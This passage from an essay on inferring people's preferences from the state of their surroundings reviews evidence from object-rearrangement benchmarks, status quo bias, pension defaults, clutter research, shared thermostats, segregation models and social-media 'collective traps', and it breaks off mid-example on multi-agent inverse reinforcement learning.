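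*Traces of Our Past*, a review of this research (Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, 2024), reports that people tend to see order as a sign that somebody has been at work. This tendency disappears, and can even reverse, when a force such as gravity could have produced the order. RLSP similarly gives little weight to changes that would have happened anyway.

People also know that others will read their surroundings, so they leave a small object on a chair to show that the seat is taken, and display things in their homes and offices to show who they are. This makes it harder for a robot to infer what they want. A shelf of serious novels may show that Alice loves reading them, or that she wants her guests to think so. If she leaves a coat on a chair to save her place, she wants it there for only a few minutes, and the robot would be wrong to hang it up or to infer a lasting preference for coats on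 chairs.

### Agreement with other observers and being right

The correlation of 0.94 in the cookie-crumb experiment measures how well the model predicts what observers will infer from traces, not how often those inferences are correct. Lopez-Brau and colleagues placed the crumbs to make some pictures clear and others ambiguous. Nobody had walked through the rooms, so participants could not be right or wrong about where a real person had gone.

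The instructions also supplied much of the optimisation assumption. They told participants that the person had gone straight to one of the three corners, to rule out someone who wandered or had several goals. Given that premise, participants' inferences were similar to the model's. Someone who finds crumbs on a real floor has no such guarantee. If a toddler dropped them, it would be a mistake to infer a goal confidently, though many observers might do so.

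Agreement between observers does matter for interpreting deliberate signals. The experiments support Armstrong and Mindermann's idea that people share assumptions about how others plan, and identify one such assumption, that people take efficient routes to their goals. A robot with the same assumptions would interpret a room roughly as a guest would. This may be enough for deliberate signals, because a coat on a chair saves the seat only if other people understand it the way its owner meant it. For everything she did not arrange as a message, the robot has to be right about her, and agreeing with her guests does not guarantee that it is.

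To test accuracy, researchers need independent information about the absent person. In *A room with a cue*, Gosling, Ko and colleagues (2002) asked observers to judge people's personalities from their offices or bedrooms alone. They compared these judgments with descriptions from the occupants themselves and from people who knew them. Observers formed similar impressions of the same occupant, and the impressions were somewhat accurate, although this varied with the trait and the kind of room. Stereotypes about sex and race accounted for part of both the agreement and the accuracy. Agreement and accuracy need separate tests because observers who share a stereotype will agree with each other whether or not it fits the person.

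This is better evidence than the crumbs because the rooms belonged to real people who could be asked about themselves. But it is about what the occupants were like, which is only loosely connected to what they wanted done with their rooms. An observer may correctly judge that the owner of a spotless office is conscientious without knowing whether she would mind someone moving the plant. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner also point out that people seem to conclude directly from a messy room that its owner is disorganised, without working out what anyone did. That shortcut could give every visitor the same unfair impression of someone like Bob, who is too busy to clean.

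*Expression of personality and relationship quality in couples' homes* notes that the rooms in this research each had one occupant. The results therefore may not carry over to shared homes.

### Learning where someone keeps the peanut butter

A robot that puts the shopping away can be tested more directly, because each object has a right place, which is where its owner would have put it. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) introduces PARSEC, a benchmark that measures how often programs choose that place. The researchers hired 72 online workers, each of whom arranged six sets of household objects in one simulated piece of furniture or storage space, such as a pantry, fridge or display shelf. This produced 432 arrangements of 93 kinds of object in 15 environments.

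For each test, the researchers took one of a user's arrangements, removed some or all of the objects and asked a program to put them back. Depending on its design, the program could use the user's other five arrangements, the objects still in place, or both. *Placement accuracy* is the share of the removed objects that it put where the user had put them. The following scores are for new users in environments of a familiar kind:

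| Program | Past arrangements used | Uses the current scene | Placement accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | Five | Yes | 0.59 |
| APRICOT-NonInteractive | Five | Yes | 0.53 |
| TidyBot-Random | One, picked at random | No | 0.44 |
| ConSOR | None | Yes | 0.37 |
| CF | Yes | No | 0.28 |
| NeatNet | Yes | No | 0.28 |
| CFFM | Yes | Yes | 0.23 |

Ramachandruni and Chernova conclude that combining past arrangements with the current scene helps. The two best programs did this, but so did CFFM, which came last. The top three all used a language model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, and were not trained on PARSEC. The language model already contained a lot of information about where people keep things, whereas the other programs had to learn it mainly from limited data. No two programs in the table differ only in whether they had access to the current scene, so the scores cannot show how much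 that information helped. Today's language models would probably do better than the 2023 one.

ConSOR is the closest counterpart to a robot that sees only the room in front of it. It scored 0.37 in familiar kinds of environment and 0.31 in unfamiliar ones, but its errors depended on how many objects were already in place. With eight or twelve, it made about as many errors as TidyBot-Random, which had a complete past arrangement to learn from. So a well-filled shelf can be as informative as a past arrangement by the same person, even to a program without a language model. However, the test made the task easier, because the objects in view were exactly where the user had put them in the arrangement the program was trying to complete.

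Some of the errors came from learning the wrong feature of an arrangement. In one example, a user had put the peanut butter on different shelves at different times because she wanted it with the bread and other sandwich ingredients. A program can find a clear pattern there by looking at which objects are together, but not by looking for her favourite shelf. When shelves were identical, people often cared more about grouping than location. A user might want all her mugs on one shelf without minding which one. In fairly empty environments, the programs were better at grouping objects than at choosing the right surface.

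### How consistent people are

Earlier tests often used invented users who followed fixed rules, such as putting eggs and soda cans on the top shelf of the fridge door. Ramachandruni and Chernova compared two such users with five real people using the same fridge. The real people's arrangements varied more between occasions, and some pairs of people had much more similar arrangements than others.

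This variation limits the accuracy of any program. Suppose Alice is equally happy to have the jam on either of two shelves, and puts it on one of them 60% of the time. Even a program with this information can predict her choice at most 60% of the time. The other 40% count as errors on the benchmark, although Alice wouldn't mind them. So a program that scores 0.59 may put fewer than 41% of the objects where their owner wouldn't want them.

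Inconsistency also makes mistakes hard to recognise. ContextSortLM's summary of a user's preferences is sensitive to odd placements, such as a coffee mug left in the fridge. One such mug can greatly weaken a careful inference too. Suppose the robot is deciding whether Alice wants her mug in the cupboard and leaves it in the fridge by mistake 5% of the time, or is happy with both places and uses them equally often. If the mug was in the cupboard in all five past arrangements, the likelihood ratio in favour of the cupboard is 0.95⁵/0.5⁵ ≈ 25. If it was in the fridge in one of the five, the ratio is only (0.95⁴ × 0.05)/0.5⁵ ≈ 1.3, and the robot can hardly tell a mistake from a flexible preference.

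More arrangements would solve this problem. If one placement in twenty is in the fridge, the ratio is about 20,000. A robot that sees a room only once cannot make this comparison, and its only evidence about mugs is the mug in the fridge.

The researchers also asked 108 people to rate the four strongest programs' predictions. After looking at a user's past arrangements, each rater marked any prediction that matched the user's preferences perfectly. For identical shelves laid out in a grid, 27% of raters found no perfect match, compared with 17% for shelves in a single column and 4% for environments with different kinds of surface. Some raters who rejected every prediction said they couldn't tell what the user wanted.

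These raters were observers too, since none of them was judging their own arrangement. Their opinions did not always agree with the users' actual choices:

| Environment | Program | Placement accuracy | Raters who saw a perfect match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelves in a column | ContextSortLM | 0.54 | 40.5% |
| Shelves in a column | APRICOT-NonInteractive | 0.50 | 45.2% |
| Shelves in a grid | ContextSortLM | 0.57 | 37.8% |
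| Shelves in a grid | APRICOT-NonInteractive | 0.50 | 43.2% |
| Different kinds of surface | ContextSortLM | 0.65 | 60.7% |
| Different kinds of surface | APRICOT-NonInteractive | 0.56 | 7.1% |

On both kinds of identical shelves, the raters more often approved of the program that was less accurate about the user. The gaps are small, and the raters saw only 36 examples, all chosen because the programs disagreed. Still, a developer who relied on the raters would have picked the less accurate program for those shelves.

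### The reasons behind an arrangement

PARSEC records where people put things but not why. Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, asked 63 people to drag objects into place in pictures of a kitchen and a living room. Each person arranged one set of objects in each room from scratch and also rearranged an existing layout there. They then rated how satisfied they were with the result and answered questions about four possible reasons for their choices:

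- *Spatial practicality*: the object fits naturally in that place.
- *Habitual convenience*: things in frequent use are easy to reach.
- *Semantic coherence*: things that people use together are close together.
- *Commonsense appropriateness*: the object is where most people would expect to find it.

People who relied more on spatial practicality, semantic coherence or habitual convenience tended to be more satisfied. A one-standard-deviation increase in the rating for either of the first two roughly tripled the odds of a higher level of satisfaction, and the same increase for habitual convenience nearly doubled them. The result for commonsense appropriateness was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. A model that included any one of these reasons, the room and the task explained only 10% to 20% of the variation in satisfaction. Much of the rest came from differences between individuals.

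The participants arranged the rooms very differently. Fashae and colleagues measured the overlap between two people's layouts by dividing the number of placements they shared by the number of distinct placements either had made. The average was 0.27. With ten objects per room, as in the researchers' worked examples, two people would put about four in the same place. The overlap was higher in the kitchen (0.33) than in the living room (0.22), probably because a stove or a sink gives people stronger reasons to put things nearby.

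A robot needs this variety to learn anything from a room, but low overlap can also mean that people don't care. If everyone were equally happy with any of three places for each of ten objects and picked one at random, the average overlap would be about 0.21, almost the same as in the living room. To distinguish taste from indifference, an observer has to see whether the same person makes the same choice again.

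Different reasons can produce the same arrangement. Mugs may be beside the kettle because Alice uses them every morning or because it is the sensible spot for them. As long as nothing changes, the robot can leave them there without knowing why. But if she gives up hot drinks, or a new kettle goes on the other side of the kitchen, the robot needs to know the reason to decide where the mugs should go. In the questionnaire, the four reasons were moderately correlated, so this ambiguity is probably common.

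Fashae and colleagues also gave a planning program four participants' ratings of the reasons and asked it to arrange the objects as those people would. The from-scratch layouts and GPT-4 gave it general information about where things go. The program put 90% and 80% of the objects in the right place in the two kitchens, and 60% and 40% in the two living rooms. In both living rooms, it put a throw pillow in a decorative bowl instead of on the sofa. Four hand-picked people are too few for a reliable average. The participants had also told the researchers what mattered to them, information that a robot looking only at a room would lack. The test therefore shows that stated reasons help to predict an arrangement, which is easier than recovering the reasons from the arrangement alone.

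### Arranged on request

Everyone in PARSEC and in the study by Fashae and colleagues arranged objects because researchers asked them to. Their layouts come much closer to meeting the optimisation assumption than most rooms do, because each participant could move every object, worked alone, had nothing else competing for her time, and finished before her preferences had much time to change. Participants in PARSEC put a mug on a particular shelf on purpose, whereas Alice may have left hers on the windowsill because the phone rang while she was drinking from it.

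So placement accuracy would probably fall if the programs had to learn from rooms as people leave them. How far it would fall depends on how much of an ordinary room is arranged deliberately, which studies of clutter in real homes could examine. But accuracy could instead rise, because the participants were arranging imaginary kitchens in which they would never cook, and may have put things down almost anywhere. In her own kitchen, a person finds out within days that the spices are too far from the stove, and can move them.

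Even a deliberate arrangement can include things that nobody wants. One participant thought many of the objects did not belong in a living room, but put them on the coffee table because they had to go somewhere. A program that learned from this layout would infer that she likes clutter on the coffee table. She would have preferred to keep these things in another room but, like the tenant who cannot afford to repair her window, she did not have that option.

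These datasets also lack evidence about what not to disturb, which is the kind RLSP is best suited to use. PARSEC, for example, has no record of people repeatedly walking past a vase and leaving it intact. The arrangements test whether a program can learn where people want things to go, which is closer to RLSP's apple-picking example than to its vase example.

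## Evidence that people live with states they do not want

In simulated pantry studies, people start with everything still to put away. At home and at work, they usually start with something already in place, such as last year's insurance plan, a savings rate their employer picked or the boxes in the garage. An observer who makes the optimisation assumption will infer that people want whatever stays in place. To test that inference, researchers need to know what the same or similar people choose from a different starting point.

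### Keeping what is already there

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, made this comparison with 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree, who answered questions about imaginary decisions. In one question, a great-uncle leaves the student an inheritance and she chooses among four investments. Some students read that the inheritance was money, and others that the uncle had already put much of it into one of the four investments and that moving it would cost almost nothing. The options were the same in both versions, so a student who simply picks her favourite should pick the same one in either.

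Most options were more popular when they were already in place. If N is the share of students who chose an option when nothing was in place, the results fit two simple formulas:

share choosing the option when it is already in place = 0.17 + 0.83 × N

share choosing it when something else is in place = 0.83 × N

These are the numbers we would see if 17% of students kept whatever they had and the other 83% chose as if from scratch. On that reading, we can work out how often an observer would be wrong to take an unchanged investment for a preferred one:

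| Would choose the option from scratch | Hold it once it is in place | Holders who would have chosen something else |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 15% |
| 25% | 38% | 34% |
| 9% | 24% | 63% |

The observer does worst with options that hardly anyone likes. The evidence about a single student is still fairly good, because she always keeps the investment if it is her favourite and keeps it 17% of the time if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of about 6. But repetition may add nothing, as with Alice's possible habit of walking round the vase. If the same people are passive every year, keeping an investment for ten years is no better evidence of what they want than keeping it for one year.

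In two other questions, the starting point seemed to affect the preference itself. In one, students playing a water commissioner divided scarce water between a town and its farmers. They gave the town 153,000 acre-feet on average if the last commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 if he had given it 300,000. In the other question, students running a consulting firm put a price on moving between an older building and a newer, more convenient one. Those in the older building valued the better location at about 10% of the newer building's rent, while those in the newer one wanted 22% off to leave. There may not be a single true value for an observer to find.

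Xiao, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with 627 Americans and found the bias in three. The exception was a question about the colour of a car.

No money was at stake in the original experiments, but Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied real health insurance choices at Harvard, where 9,185 employees belonged to eight plans in 1986. Blue Cross/Blue Shield had been the dominant plan in 1980, before several competitors arrived. Among employees aged 52 to 61, it still covered 50.0% of those who had enrolled by 1979, but only 24.7% of those who had enrolled in the last two years. In the youngest group, the figures were 27.4% and 6.4%.

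Half of the older long-standing employees were enrolled in Blue Cross, so an observer who assumed that people optimise would conclude that half of them liked it best. But if these members had the same tastes as new colleagues of their own age, at least half of them would have picked another plan when choosing from scratch. By the same comparison, the observer would be wrong about at least three in four members in the youngest group. Fewer than 4% of all employees changed plans in an ordinary year. Samuelson and Zeckhauser calculate that employees would have had to switch more than ten times as often for the long-standing members' choices to resemble the newcomers'.

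People can also keep a choice for years without having thought hard about it. Academics who saved with the pension fund TIAA could change how they split new contributions between bonds and shares every year, free of charge. Only 28% had ever done so, after an average of 12 years in the scheme. Only one member in three thought the original split was an informed choice, and one in four called it a guess, so an observer who took these stable splits for considered judgements about risk would often be wrong. New and old members of the same age chose fairly similar splits, so this is weak evidence of status quo bias.

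### Savings rates that employers chose

An employer can change the starting point for its whole workforce. Many workers in the United States save for retirement through a workplace account called a 401(k). Under the older system, a new employee saved nothing until she signed up. Under *automatic enrolment*, the employer pays part of her salary into the account unless she opts out.

*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) found that automatic enrolment greatly increased participation in a company's retirement savings plan. Many of the employees who joined this way kept both the default savings rate and the default investment fund, a combination that few people hired earlier had picked for themselves. An observer who assumed that employees chose what suited them best would have to conclude that people hired after the change had very different tastes from colleagues hired shortly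 before it. Madrian and Shea instead suggest that employees kept the defaults out of inertia and because they tended to treat them as investment advice. An employee who does this may think she has the best plan available, even though her employer never meant to recommend it.

The same observer would misjudge people who have to sign up for themselves. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, an overview from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, charts saving among employees hired before a switch to automatic enrolment. About 25% were saving after one month, 55% after two and 80% after 20. After one month, the observer would have concluded that three in four employees did not want to save. If the workforce stayed roughly the same, the observer would have been wrong about nearly three-quarters of those non-savers.

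This catching up is one reason recent estimates of the lasting effect of defaults are much smaller than early ones. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in the savings rate, or both. The new rules covered only people hired after a certain date, so the researchers could compare 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

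Extrapolating from the first year, as early research had done, the policies appeared to raise saving by 2.6% of income, but the full estimate was 0.6%. Some of the difference arose because employees left before they were entitled to all of their employer's contributions, which has little to do with what they wanted. Employees also cashed out 42% of their balances when they changed jobs. And those who had not been enrolled automatically raised their own savings rates over time, closing much of the gap. Nine firms are a small sample, but Beshears, Choi and Laibson (2018) also found a small effect in *Potential vs. Realized Savings under Automatic Enrollment*. They estimate that eight years after hiring, automatic enrolment had increased retirement balances by only 4% to 5% of one year's pay.

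Automatic yearly increases in savings rates show how easily an observer can mistake silence for consent. Earlier researchers had reported that about 85% of employees accepted these increases when they were the default, but they could mostly see only who had opted out before the first increase was due. Choi and colleagues looked at 21 plans and found that only 43% of employees had their savings rate go up when the first increase was due. By the third increase, the figure was 29%. Acceptance was higher in plans run by the investment company Vanguard, at around 60%, but still well below 85%.

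A default set by someone else is poor evidence of what people want at first, but better evidence once they have had time and a reason to change it. Using data from more than 100 US pension plans, *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) found that the effect of automatic enrolment on saving had shrunk considerably between 12 and 36 months. Even then, the retirement account is incomplete evidence, because some of the additional saving is financed by debt, as Reuter notes in a review. Someone who sees only the account would think these employees had decided to save more, when some of them had also borrowed more.

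### Homes full of things

Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles spent four days with each of 32 families with young children and two working parents, recording how they used their homes. According to the University of California's *Book documents cluttered paradise of middle class*, only 25% of the garages had room for a car, because the rest were so full of possessions. An observer who assumed that people arrange their homes as they want them would conclude that three families in four preferred to use the garage for storage. Some of them probably did, since a car comes to little harm outdoors in Los Angeles, but to find out which ones, we need to know how they felt about their full garages.

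Saxbe and Repetti (2010), in *For Better or Worse?*, measured cortisol, a hormone involved in stress, in saliva samples taken from 30 married couples four times a day for three days. In another paper that year, they compared the cortisol levels of 60 spouses with the words each had used while giving a tour of their home. Cortisol normally falls during the day, and a smaller fall is associated with poorer health. Cortisol fell less in wives who talked more about clutter and unfinished jobs, and their mood grew more depressed as the day went on. The cortisol result held after allowing for the women's marital satisfaction and tendency toward negative emotions.

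This suggests that many people live in homes that bother them, but it doesn't prove that the clutter was to blame. Saxbe and Repetti also found that when one spouse had high cortisol, the other tended to as well, so a woman might be stressed because her husband is. Quinn (2025), in *Home clutter and mental well-being*, surveyed 501 adults, mostly women in the UK, and found that those who rated their homes as more cluttered had more negative feelings. But Quinn points out that people who are stressed or depressed may have less motivation to tidy up, in which case the mess would reflect how they have been feeling rather than how they like their homes.

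The most important finding for a robot, which Quinn reports from earlier research, is that clutter predicted lower well-being when residents rated it themselves, but not when the rating was objective. People seem to have their own rules about where things belong and to feel worse when somebody breaks them. The same heap of coats can annoy one member of a household while another hardly notices it, so even a precise measurement of the heap would not show a robot whether anyone minded.

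A person can also want to keep every object in a room and still dislike the room. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a survey of 1,394 people who had sought advice about disorganisation. Those who saw their favourite possessions as part of themselves felt more at home, but past a certain point, possessions become clutter and make people feel worse. An observer could correctly infer that the owner wanted to keep each object, yet be wrong to conclude that she was happy with the room.

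None of this evidence gives an error rate like the one for Harvard's health plans, because people can feel worse in a cluttered home without being willing to spend a weekend clearing it.

### The price of changing things

Clearing the garage would take Alice a weekend. If she would rather go to the beach, her full garage also reflects that preference. Economists would say that she has optimised perfectly well and that the observer simply left effort out of her reward function.

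Samuelson and Zeckhauser accept that sticking with an existing choice can be rational. Switching can take money or effort, and finding a better option takes time. Thinking also takes effort, so it can make sense to analyse a decision once and keep the result until something important changes. They argue that these reasons can't explain the results of most of their experiments, where switching was free and all the information was on the page. A student might still have kept an existing budget because they assumed somebody had chosen it for a good reason.

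The reply is stronger at Harvard. Blue Cross let its members choose their own doctors. A member who had seen the same doctor for ten years might have had to leave that doctor to join one of the newer plans, while a new employee often had no doctor to lose. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper version that kept the choice of doctor, 466 of its members moved to it within a year, more than the total number of employees who changed plans in either of the next two years. So the comparison with newcomers probably overstates how many long-standing members were in the wrong plan.

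For pensions, Choukhmane estimates that a switching cost of about $250 can explain why people stay with the default. Earlier studies needed a cost of thousands of dollars, which seems implausible for a form that takes minutes to fill in. The estimate is lower because an employee who saves too little this year can make up for it later, so waiting need not hurt her much and a small switching cost can explain it. New employees may also have little reason to hurry if they are not yet entitled to keep their employer's contributions.

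On this account, keeping the default shows only that an employee does not expect to lose more than about $250 by leaving it alone for now, not that she likes it best. The $250 is a number in a model, not an actual fee, and could represent the nuisance of paperwork, the effort of thinking about retirement, or procrastination.

The reply preserves the idea that people are optimising, but it changes what the state is evidence of. Alice's garage may show that clearing it isn't worth the effort to her, but a robot that could do the work for her needs to know whether she would like it cleared.

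### Three reasons for the same full garage

Alice's garage might stay full because she likes it full, because clearing it isn't worth the effort to her, or because she wants it cleared but keeps putting it off. The table shows the value to her of clearing it in each case. As in the earlier garage example, the work takes 4 units of effort and the benefit comes one period later. In the third case, she gives half weight to anything not immediate.

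| Alice's reason | Later benefit of a clear garage | Clearing it today | Clearing it today with half the effort | Arranging today to clear it next weekend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes it full | −1 | −5 | −3 | −5 |
| It isn't worth the effort | 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| She puts it off | 6 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

In all three cases, clearing the garage today has a negative value, so it stays full. The second and third Alice give today's work the same value, so no observer could tell them apart by watching what they do each weekend, although one of them is acting against her own judgement.

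Watching for longer can make the inference worse. Suppose an observer assumes that Alice makes a fresh Boltzmann choice every weekend. It will expect her to clear the garage on 27% of weekends if doing so is worth −1 to her, and on fewer than 1% if it is worth −5. If the observer starts with even odds on these two values, ten weekends without any clearing will make it 96% confident that she likes the garage full. But the work is just as tiring and just as easy to put off every weekend, so the tenth weekend may add almost no evidence to the first.

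Making it easier to clear the garage distinguishes the Alice who likes it full from the other two, because she would still refuse if a helper did half the work, while the others would accept. The cheaper Blue Cross plan was a natural experiment of this kind, because it let members save money without giving up their doctors. A household robot could also do some of the work, so if it preserved the mess out of respect for Alice's wishes, it would serve only the Alice who likes it.

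To tell the remaining two possibilities apart, the observer can ask Alice today to agree to clear the garage next weekend. If she tends to put things off, she will agree, and would pay up to 1 unit now to make the agreement binding. If she thinks clearing the garage isn't worth the effort, she will decline. Paying to restrict one's own later choices is strong evidence of this kind of inconsistency, because a person who expected to choose well next weekend would have no reason to pay. But refusing to pay doesn't show that Alice is consistent. Like the naive diner who doesn't expect to be tempted by donuts, she may be sure that she will clear the garage anyway.

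Automatic increases in pension saving come close to this test, though without the payment. Many employees left a future increase in place and then avoided it when it was due. People who like the idea of saving more next year but not today would behave this way, but so would employees who had not noticed the increase until it was about to happen.

*Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) used experiments to distinguish such explanations. Employees in Afghanistan were randomly assigned to different versions of a savings account linked to their salaries. Enrolling them by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as adding 50% to whatever they saved. After varying other conditions to find out why, the researchers concluded that the main causes were present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the present, and the mental effort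 of thinking through different ways to save. Present bias can lead people to put off a change they want, while the mental effort is a real burden of changing. Account balances alone could not have shown that both contributed.

Asking people is cheaper than running an experiment. Quinn's survey, for example, asked participants how strongly they intended to do a major clear-out at some point. If Alice says she firmly intends to clear out her garage, she probably doesn't like it full, but she could later decide that the work isn't worth it. It is more useful to ask what she would give up to have it cleared, and whether she has already planned to clear it and failed.

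Another approach is to see what people choose when they have to start again. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a small West German town that had to move to make way for a mine. Planners suggested scores of layouts for the new site, and the residents picked one very similar to the old town's winding streets, which had developed over centuries without a plan. Keeping the old layout no longer saved them any effort. Samuelson and Zeckhauser attribute the choice to status quo bias, because the old layout was probably inefficient for modern life. But people can also grow fond of a street plan because they have always lived with it, and we cannot tell from the choice alone which explanation is right.

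## States produced by several people with different goals

Suppose Alice shares her flat with Carl. She wants the thermostat at 18 degrees and he wants it at 24. They may compromise on 21. Or each may change it whenever they walk past, so that it shows whatever the last person wanted. A robot that assumes the flat has one occupant and finds the thermostat at 21 will infer that this person likes 21 degrees, which neither Alice nor Carl does.

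This mistake doesn't require any bias or inertia. Alice and Carl can both know exactly what they want and act on it. Suppose each person's discomfort grows with the square of the distance from their favourite temperature, and let w be Alice's share of the influence over the thermostat. The setting that minimises their weighted discomfort is

setting = 18w + 24(1 − w)

With equal influence, they settle on 21. If Carl has twice as much influence as Alice, they settle on 22. An observer who sees the thermostat has to work out two favourite temperatures and the split of influence from a single number. Flatmates with equal influence who wanted 20 and 22 would also settle on 21.

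A robot that keeps the flat at 21 degrees does no harm while Alice and Carl are both at home, because they agreed on that temperature. But if Alice goes away for a week, the robot will keep the flat three degrees colder than Carl wants, which benefits nobody.

If they overrule each other instead of agreeing, what the robot finds depends on when it looks. Suppose Carl works from home and has the thermostat to himself for 16 hours a day. The robot will find it at 24 two-thirds of the time because of his schedule, not because of how much he cares. More readings help only if the robot allows for two people. If half the readings are 18 and half are 24, a robot that assumes one occupant and random error will infer that this person aims for 21 and typically misses by 3, even though the thermostat was never set to 21.

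Influence can also be so unequal that the state contains no information about what some of the people living with it want. If a landlord locks the thermostat at 18 degrees, the temperature is evidence of what the landlord wants, perhaps only a lower heating bill. It would be 18 degrees whether the tenants were comfortable or freezing. They are like the tenant who can't afford to repair her window, except that the landlord's choice has removed their options.

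### Neighbourhoods that nobody aimed at

A group can also produce a state that none of its members intended, unlike a compromise, which both people at least accepted, or a locked thermostat, which reflects what one person wanted.

The best-known example is the model of segregation that the economist Thomas Schelling published in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). Two kinds of people live on a grid with some empty squares, and a person moves if too small a share of their neighbours on the surrounding squares are of their own kind. In Uri Wilensky's version for the NetLogo modelling software (1997), if everyone wants at least 30% of their neighbours to be like them, they end up with about 70% on average.

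An observer who assumed that people live where they want to would wrongly infer a strong preference for living among their own kind. These people would be just as content in a thoroughly mixed town. If the two kinds alternated like the squares of a chessboard, half the neighbours of anyone away from the edge would be of the same kind. Even in the corners, a third would be, so nobody would move.

The town becomes segregated because each move affects other people. Suppose a woman has seven neighbours, three of them like her (43%). If one of the three leaves, two of the remaining six are like her (33%), and she stays. If another leaves, only one of five is like her (20%), so she moves too, which lowers the share of similar neighbours for anyone like her who stays behind. Her arrival somewhere else raises that share for her group there and lowers it for the other.

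The model shows that a segregated town is compatible with mild preferences, but not that people's preferences are mild, because real segregation has other causes, including discrimination and differences in income. To learn how strong people's preferences are, an observer would have to ask them or watch what makes them move.

### Accounts that students keep and would pay to abolish

The people in Schelling's model don't mind the outcome they produce, but people can also sustain an outcome they would pay to end. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (*American Economic Review*, 2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues looked for this among American college students who used TikTok or Instagram.

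The researchers first measured how much money each student would require to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. A computer drew a random offer, and a student chosen for the study would receive it if it exceeded the amount she required, so she had no reason to exaggerate. On average, TikTok users required $55 and Instagram users $47. Only 8% of TikTok users and 14% of Instagram users would have deactivated their accounts without payment.

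The researchers then described a mass deactivation that they would carry out if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university. In one version, they would ask every participating student to deactivate their account in return for money. In another, one randomly chosen student would decide whether all the participants, herself included, had to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The others would receive just enough money to compensate them. In this second version, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have given up money to make everyone deactivate.

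| Average payment that users required | TikTok | Instagram | Maps apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| To leave alone | $55 | $47 | $49 |
| To leave when the researchers ask all participants to leave | $39 | $37 | $41 |
| To have all participants leave | −$24 | −$6 | $17 |

A negative number means that users would pay. The first and last rows differ because they compare having an account with different alternatives. A student who leaves alone is left out of something her friends are doing, whereas if everyone leaves, there is nothing to be left out of. Bursztyn and colleagues express this as

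value of having an account = value of the platform existing − value of being without it while others use it

For TikTok, the calculation is 55 = −24 − (−79). By this calculation, being without TikTok while everyone else uses it costs the average user $79 over four weeks, compared with nobody having it. For Instagram, the cost is $53.

Nearly all of these students wanted to keep their TikTok accounts, given that everyone else had one. An observer who found the app on their phones could correctly infer this, but would be wrong to conclude that most were glad TikTok existed. Among users who said they would prefer a world without the platform, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying, given by 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. A third of those on TikTok also mentioned addiction, so weakness of will is part of the explanation.

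The maps apps were a check on the method. If students disliked digital products in general, or if the questions biased people towards negative answers, maps should have scored badly too. But users valued them at $17 even when everyone would have had to give them up. That is $32 less than they valued keeping maps while others kept theirs, and fear of being left out is unlikely to explain the difference, since being the only person without a maps app has little social effect. The researchers suggest that it may arise because some people dislike big technology companies or other people's use of their phones. The drop for Instagram was $21 larger. If the same general causes also reduced Instagram's value by $32, being left out would explain only the remaining $21, which would not be enough to make the average negative.

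The evidence is also stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. Instagram's average of −$6 is indistinguishable from zero because, with 235 users and widely scattered answers, its standard error is about $7. TikTok's average of −$24 is nearly five standard errors below zero. Yet fewer TikTok users (33%) than Instagram users (57%) said they would prefer a world without the platform when the researchers asked them directly. Removing a platform from the world is a bigger change than removing it from one university for four weeks, but it is unclear why this would affect the results for the two platforms so differently.

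The students were not typical of all users. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users whom the researchers approached were willing to take part, and those who refused may have valued their accounts more. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39% still said they would prefer a world without the platform. When the two groups are weighted by size, about 47% of the Instagram users approached preferred this. The final sample was also mostly female and left out students who failed attention checks or twice disowned their answers.

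The researchers did not recruit two-thirds of the students at any university, so no mass deactivation took place. Participants in the Instagram study put the chance of success at 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely did not value the platform more highly. The researchers argue that they probably underestimated the problem, since some of a student's friends would have kept their accounts even in a mass deactivation.

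### A norm that most people privately reject

A group can also maintain a state because its members are wrong about one another's views. Few married women in Saudi Arabia worked outside the home when Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) ran the experiments in *Misperceived Social Norms*. Husbands usually had the final word on whether their wives took a job, so an observer might have inferred that most husbands opposed their wives working.

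The researchers surveyed about 500 young married men in Riyadh, asking each whether women should be allowed to work outside the home and how many of the others in the room he thought would agree. In private, 87% agreed, but nearly three-quarters underestimated how many of the others did. The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure and offered everyone a choice between a gift card and a service that would help their wives find jobs. Among the men who were told the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the rest.

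Several months later, 16% of the wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the other group. The difference in how many worked outside the home was small and could have been due to chance.

The men's private opinions were the same in both groups, so the experiment changed behaviour by changing what they believed about other men. An observer who saw only how the families lived could not have told whether a husband objected to his wife working or feared that his neighbours would object. But most of the informed men still did not choose the service, so mistaken beliefs about other men were only part of the reason so few wives worked.

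### What one equilibrium leaves open

In game theory, a *Nash equilibrium* is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. A campus where everybody uses TikTok because everybody else does is close to one. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) analyses what an observer can infer about people's rewards from a single equilibrium.

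The example is a version of the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. They earn 3 each if both hunt the stag, 1 each if both hunt hares, and nothing if they choose differently. Both matching choices are equilibria, because a hunter who switches alone gets nothing.

Suppose the observer sees both hunt the stag. All it can conclude is that each hunter likes the stag at least as much as a hare *when the other is hunting the stag*. The remaining rewards could be anything. Freihaut and Ramponi give two sets of rewards that fit the observation as well as the true ones do:

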